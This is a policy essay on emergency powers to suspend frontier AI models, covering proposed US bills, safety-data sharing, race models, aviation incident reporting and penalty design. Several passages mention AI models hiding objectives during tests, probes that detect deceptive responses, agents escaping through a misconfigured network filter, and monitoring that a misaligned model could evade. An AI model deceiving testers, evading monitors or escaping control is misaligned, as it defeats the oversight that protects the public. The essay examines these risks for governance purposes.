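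The ban on early court review is the FRONTIER Act's most vulnerable part. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state censoring films had to prove its case and get a prompt decision from a judge. If an order restricted speech, a wait of up to 45 days for any review would be hard to defend under that rule. Congress could let a developer ask for a ruling within a few days while the order remained in force. The AI Kill Switch Act allows an immediate challenge but gives the court no deadline.

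### Due process and expertise

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property or stops its business, except in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let health inspectors seize poultry they considered rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A dangerous AI model could do far more harm than rotten poultry in the time a hearing would take.

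This justifies acting first but doesn't excuse a poor hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act offers a better hearing because it gives the developer access to the evidence and puts the burden of proof on the secretary. But the secretary would still decide whether their own order was a mistake. Neither bill promises compensation for a mistaken order. A neutral hearing officer with the power to lift an order would answer much of this objection, but would sometimes overrule a cautious secretary.

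Officials may also lack the expertise to recognise an imminent catastrophe. Commerce, like California, would have to compete with developers for specialists. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce charge fees to cover the cost of registering developers but provides no other money for the new office. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would carry out the AI Kill Switch Act, but its expertise in computer security wouldn't help much with pathogens.

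Verification organisations are meant to fill this gap. They could pay higher salaries than a government agency, and their referrals would give the secretary an independent warning. But few organisations can yet do this work, and only very large developers would have to hire one. For other developers, Commerce would depend on incident reports and its own tests.

The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published methods that apply to the danger, so a secretary who wants more discretion could choose not to publish any. The secretary may also overrule the under secretary, who is supposed to be the expert. If the bill required the secretary to publish methods within a year of the law taking effect, with an exception for new dangers, courts and developers could more easily check whether an order has a technical basis.

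### Several orders at once

Both bills authorize orders against one developer at a time. An order can also cover the developer's affiliates and people who knowingly help break the order, but not a competitor with a similar model.

Still, the FRONTIER Act does not prevent the secretary from serving several orders on the same day. Suppose one technique can make models from developers A, B and C give instructions for making a pathogen. The secretary could make a separate determination about each model, suspend all three and require each to pass the same test before it returns. Each developer would then have less reason to fear losing customers while it waits. The developers would also not need an agreement with one another, so there would be little antitrust risk.

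But the developers would need to know about each other's orders. The bill requires publication only of final orders, and the secretary may redact them. If A didn't know that B and C were also waiting, it might fight its order harder or press for an early return. The secretary could tell all three that they were under the same restriction, without revealing details of their models.

If A passed the test first, the secretary would have to let it return even if B and C were still suspended. This rewards A for fixing the problem quickly but rules out a common release date. A fourth developer whose model never had the weakness could keep selling it throughout. Like the European Commission, the secretary couldn't order a general slowdown, because each order requires a finding about a particular developer's model.

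The AI Kill Switch Act would be even less useful for coordination. If A's model had caused an incident and B's and C's had not, Homeland Security could suspend A but could not act against B or C, even if their models had the same weakness.

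## Choices in designing the power

A legislature that gives officials power over AI developers first has to decide which safety data the officials may demand. A document that helps a regulator prevent an accident may also help a competitor build a stronger model, so the kind of data largely determines who should see it.

### Four kinds of safety data

An authority can ask for four kinds of safety data: incident reports, evaluation results, safeguard weaknesses such as jailbreaks, and details of internal deployment.

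In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that only governments receive details of training runs and planned uses. Governments, other developers and outside experts would all receive evaluation results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. The line between these two categories is hard to draw, as they admit, because a technique for keeping a model under control can also make it more capable. The table follows their approach but gives competitors less information.

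| Kind of data | What the regulator should get | What competitors should get |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, including near misses | The full account, with logs on request | A prompt warning about the cause, without the company's name |
| Evaluation results | Full results and methods | The test itself, but not a rival's scores |
| Safeguard weaknesses | The technique and the models it works on | Enough for security staff to check their own models |
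| Details of internal deployment | Regular confidential reports | At most, confirmation that a rival is keeping to a common limit |

Incidents and weaknesses are the best things for developers to share with each other. A company that learns another firm's agents escaped through a badly configured network filter can check its own filters without knowing how capable the agents were. A score on a hacking test, by contrast, reveals how good a rival's next model is. Kolt and colleagues favor sharing such results so that other developers can prepare for a danger before their own models pose it. Competitors could get much of that benefit by running the same test on their own models, and the regulator could warn them that some model has passed a dangerous level.

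Information about internal deployment needs the most secrecy. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking companies how long their internally deployed models work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models. They also propose that companies report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. A regulator could use the answers to judge how far an accident could spread before anyone noticed. But publishing them would show competitors how the company does its research, and publishing details of its monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it.

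Kolt and colleagues would let developers receive information only if they also contribute it. In a voluntary scheme, this discourages free riding. Under a legal duty, large developers contribute anyway, so the rule would mainly exclude small ones whose users may be exposed to the same weakness. Urgent warnings should go to every developer with an affected model. Requiring contributions makes more sense for shared tests and research, which are less urgent.

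### What the receiving authority needs

Kolt and colleagues say that an authority has to keep the data secure, understand them, have the legal power and resources to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might receive the reports in their own fields. Specialists would understand those reports better, but a company in an emergency should not have to work out which agency to call. A single office could take every report and pass it to specialists, provided they protect it equally well.

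Officials can't tell whether a report is true just by reading it, and how much access they need to check it depends on the claim. If a developer reports that its model can write working attack code, testers can confirm this by having the model write some. A claim that the model has no hidden objective is much harder to check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that has none, so more tests of the same kind don't solve the problem.

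Testers with access to a model's internal activity can look for other evidence there. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, the probes would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. Officials could use a flag as a reason to investigate, but it would hardly be enough to justify an order. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

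Of seven governance instruments examined closely, including SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, none consistently matched the safety claims it covers to the access that independent testers usually have. The European Commission's power to demand model weights narrows that gap in principle. A law that gives officials only documents and ordinary use of a model should not treat a clean test record as proof that the model is safe.

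Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar check at eight developers every quarter would take 96 weeks of specialist work a year, or roughly two full-time employees. A proper programme would cover more systems and need people with other skills, but this suggests that a small inspectorate could be useful if it could recruit capable people and get them good access to developers' systems.

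In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) of the AI company Martian propose a way to involve more outsiders. Developers would have to publish a small model trained like the large one, with between 0.5 and 5 percent of its parameters. They estimate that an eight-billion-parameter version would cost under $100,000. In experiments they cite, researchers transferred safety fixes from small models to somewhat larger ones, but none that received a fix had more than eight billion parameters. Officials and researchers could practise on small models, but testing one can't establish what the full model can do. The duty would also begin only after a public release, too late for a model already in use inside the company.

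### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise risk

The argument for keeping test scores from competitors draws heavily on a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level; otherwise there is a disaster.

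Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher µ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with *e* at 1 and µ at 2. If both capabilities are public, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3. This gives it a score of 1.2, the most the rival could score with no precautions at all. At a safety level of 0.5, the leader would score only 1.0, and the rival could beat it by cutting its own safety below 0.2. With the leader at 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance would be 25 percent.

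Knowing a rival's capability can let the leading team choose more safety when its lead is wide. Against a rival with a capability of 0.3, an informed leader could choose complete safety and still win, while an uninformed one would stay at a safety level of 0.75. The table uses the paper's formulas to average over all possible capabilities of two teams.

| Enmity and importance of skill | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
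|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in both cases where teams have information. The race is safest in every row when teams have no information, but developers know a lot about their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Openness is more dangerous in the first two rows and safer in the third, where enmity is low and skill matters less.

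The result also depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their version, a lead of 0.3 might give a 57 percent or a 95 percent chance of winning, depending on how decisive small leads are. They find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They wrote about states and military technology, and expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That describes much AI development, but an AI company that loses the lead can usually keep selling its models and try again. The race model therefore supports caution about sharing scores but doesn't justify secrecy in general.

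Another limitation is that the teams choose their safety level only once. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms keep responding to each other, and hidden progress makes pacing harder. The two results are compatible if an inspector confirms that every leading developer is keeping to a common limit, without revealing how close any is to overtaking the others.

A wide gap also may not calm the team that is behind. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who fell behind took more risks. A ranking of unreleased models could therefore push close rivals to race and make laggards reckless.

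Sharing the technology itself might have the opposite effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that if every developer published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. An American law that forced companies to publish their most valuable research would also invite claims for compensation like the one Monsanto made over its pesticide data.

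### Aviation's confidential reporting system

An authority can share only what it learns, and the fear of punishment affects what people tell it. American aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

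The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a voluntary reporting programme, but asked the space agency NASA to run it because it recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake, including their own.

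The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protections. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved and returns the part of the form that names the reporter, without keeping a copy. The FAA may not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The program does not protect reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

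The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026, NASA said the system usually received more than 10,000 a month and had received more than 2.3 million in total. Its analysts had sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could correct a problem. That is roughly one for every 280 reports, so somebody has to read every report to find the few that warrant an alert.

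### Whether protection reveals what compulsion misses

The most useful evidence comes from Denmark, where a 1997 freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). In 2001 parliament made reporting mandatory, but barred the authority from disclosing reports and prosecutors from using them against the people who filed them. A Danish paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, described a "clear improvement in reporting" after two years.

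After a near collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. A court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then filed half as many incident reports, Moxon wrote for the aviation news site FlightGlobal.

In the United States, air traffic controllers got their own protected reporting programme, which sends copies of its reports to NASA. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers' share of the reports NASA received rose from about 1 percent to about 10 percent, and NASA officials thought the reports had become more candid and detailed. Some of that increase may only reflect the added copies. The FAA also says that much of what airline employees report under a similar programme "would otherwise be unobtainable", but it has an interest in defending the programme.

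These cases show fairly well that people report less when they expect publicity or prosecution, though none compares voluntary and compulsory reports of the same events. They don't show that reporting has to be voluntary, since Denmark got better results by combining a duty to report with protection for people who report. Voluntary programmes also leave gaps because not all airlines and staff take part, according to a finding by the congressional watchdog GAO that the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

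Protection for those who report can go too far. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* describes an official audit that found inconsistent use and potential abuse of the programme for airline employees, and advised the FAA to make clear that it was not an amnesty. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. Reported controller errors rose 53 percent between the fiscal years 2009 and 2010, and the US Department of Transportation's inspector general could not establish why. The FAA attributed the rise partly to its increased use of data. Punishing an AI company for sending more reports than its competitors would soon reduce the number of reports the regulator receives.

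### Using both kinds of report

An AI law could combine a duty to report serious incidents with a protected channel for everything else. The duty would cover theft of model weights, injuries and loss of control outside a test environment, because the public can't rely on companies to disclose them voluntarily. The protected channel would cover near misses, suspicious behaviour in tests and concerns that an engineer can't yet prove. Under the state laws, a company doesn't have to report a model that escapes its control without hurting anyone, which is the same kind of event as the other airline's near miss in 1974.

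Anonymity would work less well than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an account of an unusual incident could identify the company even without its name. An AI reporting system would have to rely more on legal limits on what officials may do with a report. A body separate from the enforcement office could receive it, and the law could waive the fine for an inadvertent violation that the company reports within, say, ten days. The waiver would not cover deliberate violations or false reports, and investigators could still use evidence from other sources.

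Companies that report safety data should be protected from punishment over what they report, but not from an order to stop a dangerous model. Some companies would withhold reports for that reason, since a suspension can cost far more than a fine. Blocking such orders would be worse, because officials would have to leave a model running when they knew it was dangerous. Officials could make companies less reluctant to report by restricting only the dangerous use where that is enough.

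Running both channels would also help expose concealment. If employees described several near misses that should have been in the company's compulsory reports, the receiving body could recommend that the enforcement office inspect the company, without handing over what the employees wrote.

### What should trigger an order

An order to stop or restrict a model can rest on several kinds of evidence.

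| Trigger | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that has occurred | Officials can point to facts | It comes too late to prevent the first disaster |
| A failed test with a published pass mark | Developers can predict the result and prepare | Developers may train for the test, and it misses unforeseen dangers |
| An official's judgement that danger is imminent | It covers dangers that nobody foresaw | Officials may be wrong or politically motivated |
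| A capability limit for all developers | No developer gains by ignoring it while others wait | It may hold back models that are safe |

A published test is the best trigger for using the power in ordinary cases, because competitors can see that the same rule applies to all of them. The pass mark would need regular revision as models and safeguards improve. Officials need some room for judgement in an emergency, but the law can limit the damage from a mistake by requiring emergency orders to expire and be reviewed sooner than ordinary ones.

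A limit on all developers addresses the race itself. Gan estimates the possible effect with a model of the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the computing power they can devote to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

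Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces the risk less in the model. If every developer had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it covers audits and lets each company choose its pace.

These percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the share of computing power that racing developers devote to research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, the model could not produce the race it assumes at any level of competition. The comparison between one developer and all of them is more informative than any single number. It supports suspending one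 developer when its particular AI model is the danger, and using a common rule when the danger is the speed of the whole industry.

### Open defiance and concealment

A trigger is useful only if companies obey the resulting order. A developer with revenue running at $65 billion a year takes in about $5.4 billion a month. If an authority orders it to hold back a model for a month, and 5 percent of that month's revenue depends on releasing the model now, ignoring the order is worth about $270 million.

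The 5 percent in the example is invented, and the calculation counts revenue but ignores costs. It also assumes that a developer caught by officials pays for all 30 days, keeps what it earned, and faces no other consequences. The $1 million fine resembles the state laws' penalty for a first violation, and $10 million a day is the FRONTIER Act's maximum for disobeying an emergency order.

| Penalty | Expected result at a 50% chance of detection | Expected result at a 100% chance of detection |
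|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | Fine of $0.5 million, net gain of $269.5 million | Fine of $1 million, net gain of $269 million |
| $10 million a day for 30 days | Fine of $150 million, net gain of $120 million | Fine of $300 million, net loss of $30 million |

The $1 million fine makes almost no difference. The daily fine deters a developer that is certain to be caught, but one that expects to escape half the time still gains. To deter it, the authority would have to either charge more than $540 million ($18 million a day) or raise the chance of detection above 90 percent.

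Open defiance is easier to deter than concealment. A company that publicly releases a model despite a ban is almost certain to be fined, and officials can keep adding to the fine or go to court until it stops. A developer that hides banned internal use, or leaves an incident out of a report, is punished only if officials find out. A heavier fine may even give it more reason to destroy evidence once it has broken the rule. Inspections, protection for whistleblowers and lower fines for companies that confess would make concealment riskier or less attractive.

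The fine might not deter even open defiance. If 10 percent of the month's revenue depended on an early release, the developer would gain about $540 million, and a $300 million fine would be too small even if it were certain to be imposed. A fine that grows with the company partly solves this problem. At the EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover, this developer would owe $1.95 billion, enough to deter the original violation, which would gain it $270 million, if the chance of detection were above about 14 percent.

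### Disputes, review and expiry

Developers and officials will disagree even when both act in good faith, so the law has to determine what happens until a dispute is settled. It can let data be shared before an arbitrator sets the price, as with pesticides, and it can apply the authority's own test from a fixed date if companies can't agree on a joint one. If a developer objects that a warning to competitors would reveal a trade secret, the authority could send a short warning at once and withhold the disputed details until a neutral reviewer has examined them.

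The official who issued an order can correct it fastest, but has a reason to defend it. A panel of technical experts would understand the evidence better than most judges, but many suitable experts have worked for the developers or hope to. Judges are independent but may take months, and they often defer to officials on technical questions. A sensible combination would be a panel that reports within days, followed by a court that can lift the order. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The standard of proof could also rise the longer an order lasts. Credible signs of danger might justify the first week of a suspension, but a suspension of several months should require test results that the developer has had a chance to answer.

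Individual orders should expire unless officials renew them on current evidence, because developers change their models and safeguards quickly. It is harder to decide whether the power itself should expire. A fixed end date forces legislators to review how officials have used the power and whether they still need it. It can also let the power lapse by accident, as happened with the Defense Production Act in 2025. Congress could make the reporting duties permanent and give only the emergency power an end date, with an automatic extension of a few months if legislators miss it.

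Secrecy can end at different times for different data. Once developers have fixed a weakness, publishing it helps researchers and smaller companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tell regulators immediately, and everyone else after a short delay, how an internal model relates to their public ones. The identities of people who reported in confidence should stay secret even if the law that created the system expires. Reports in Denmark fell by half after the authority had to open its files, and AI engineers who expect a later government to open theirs have good reason to report less now.
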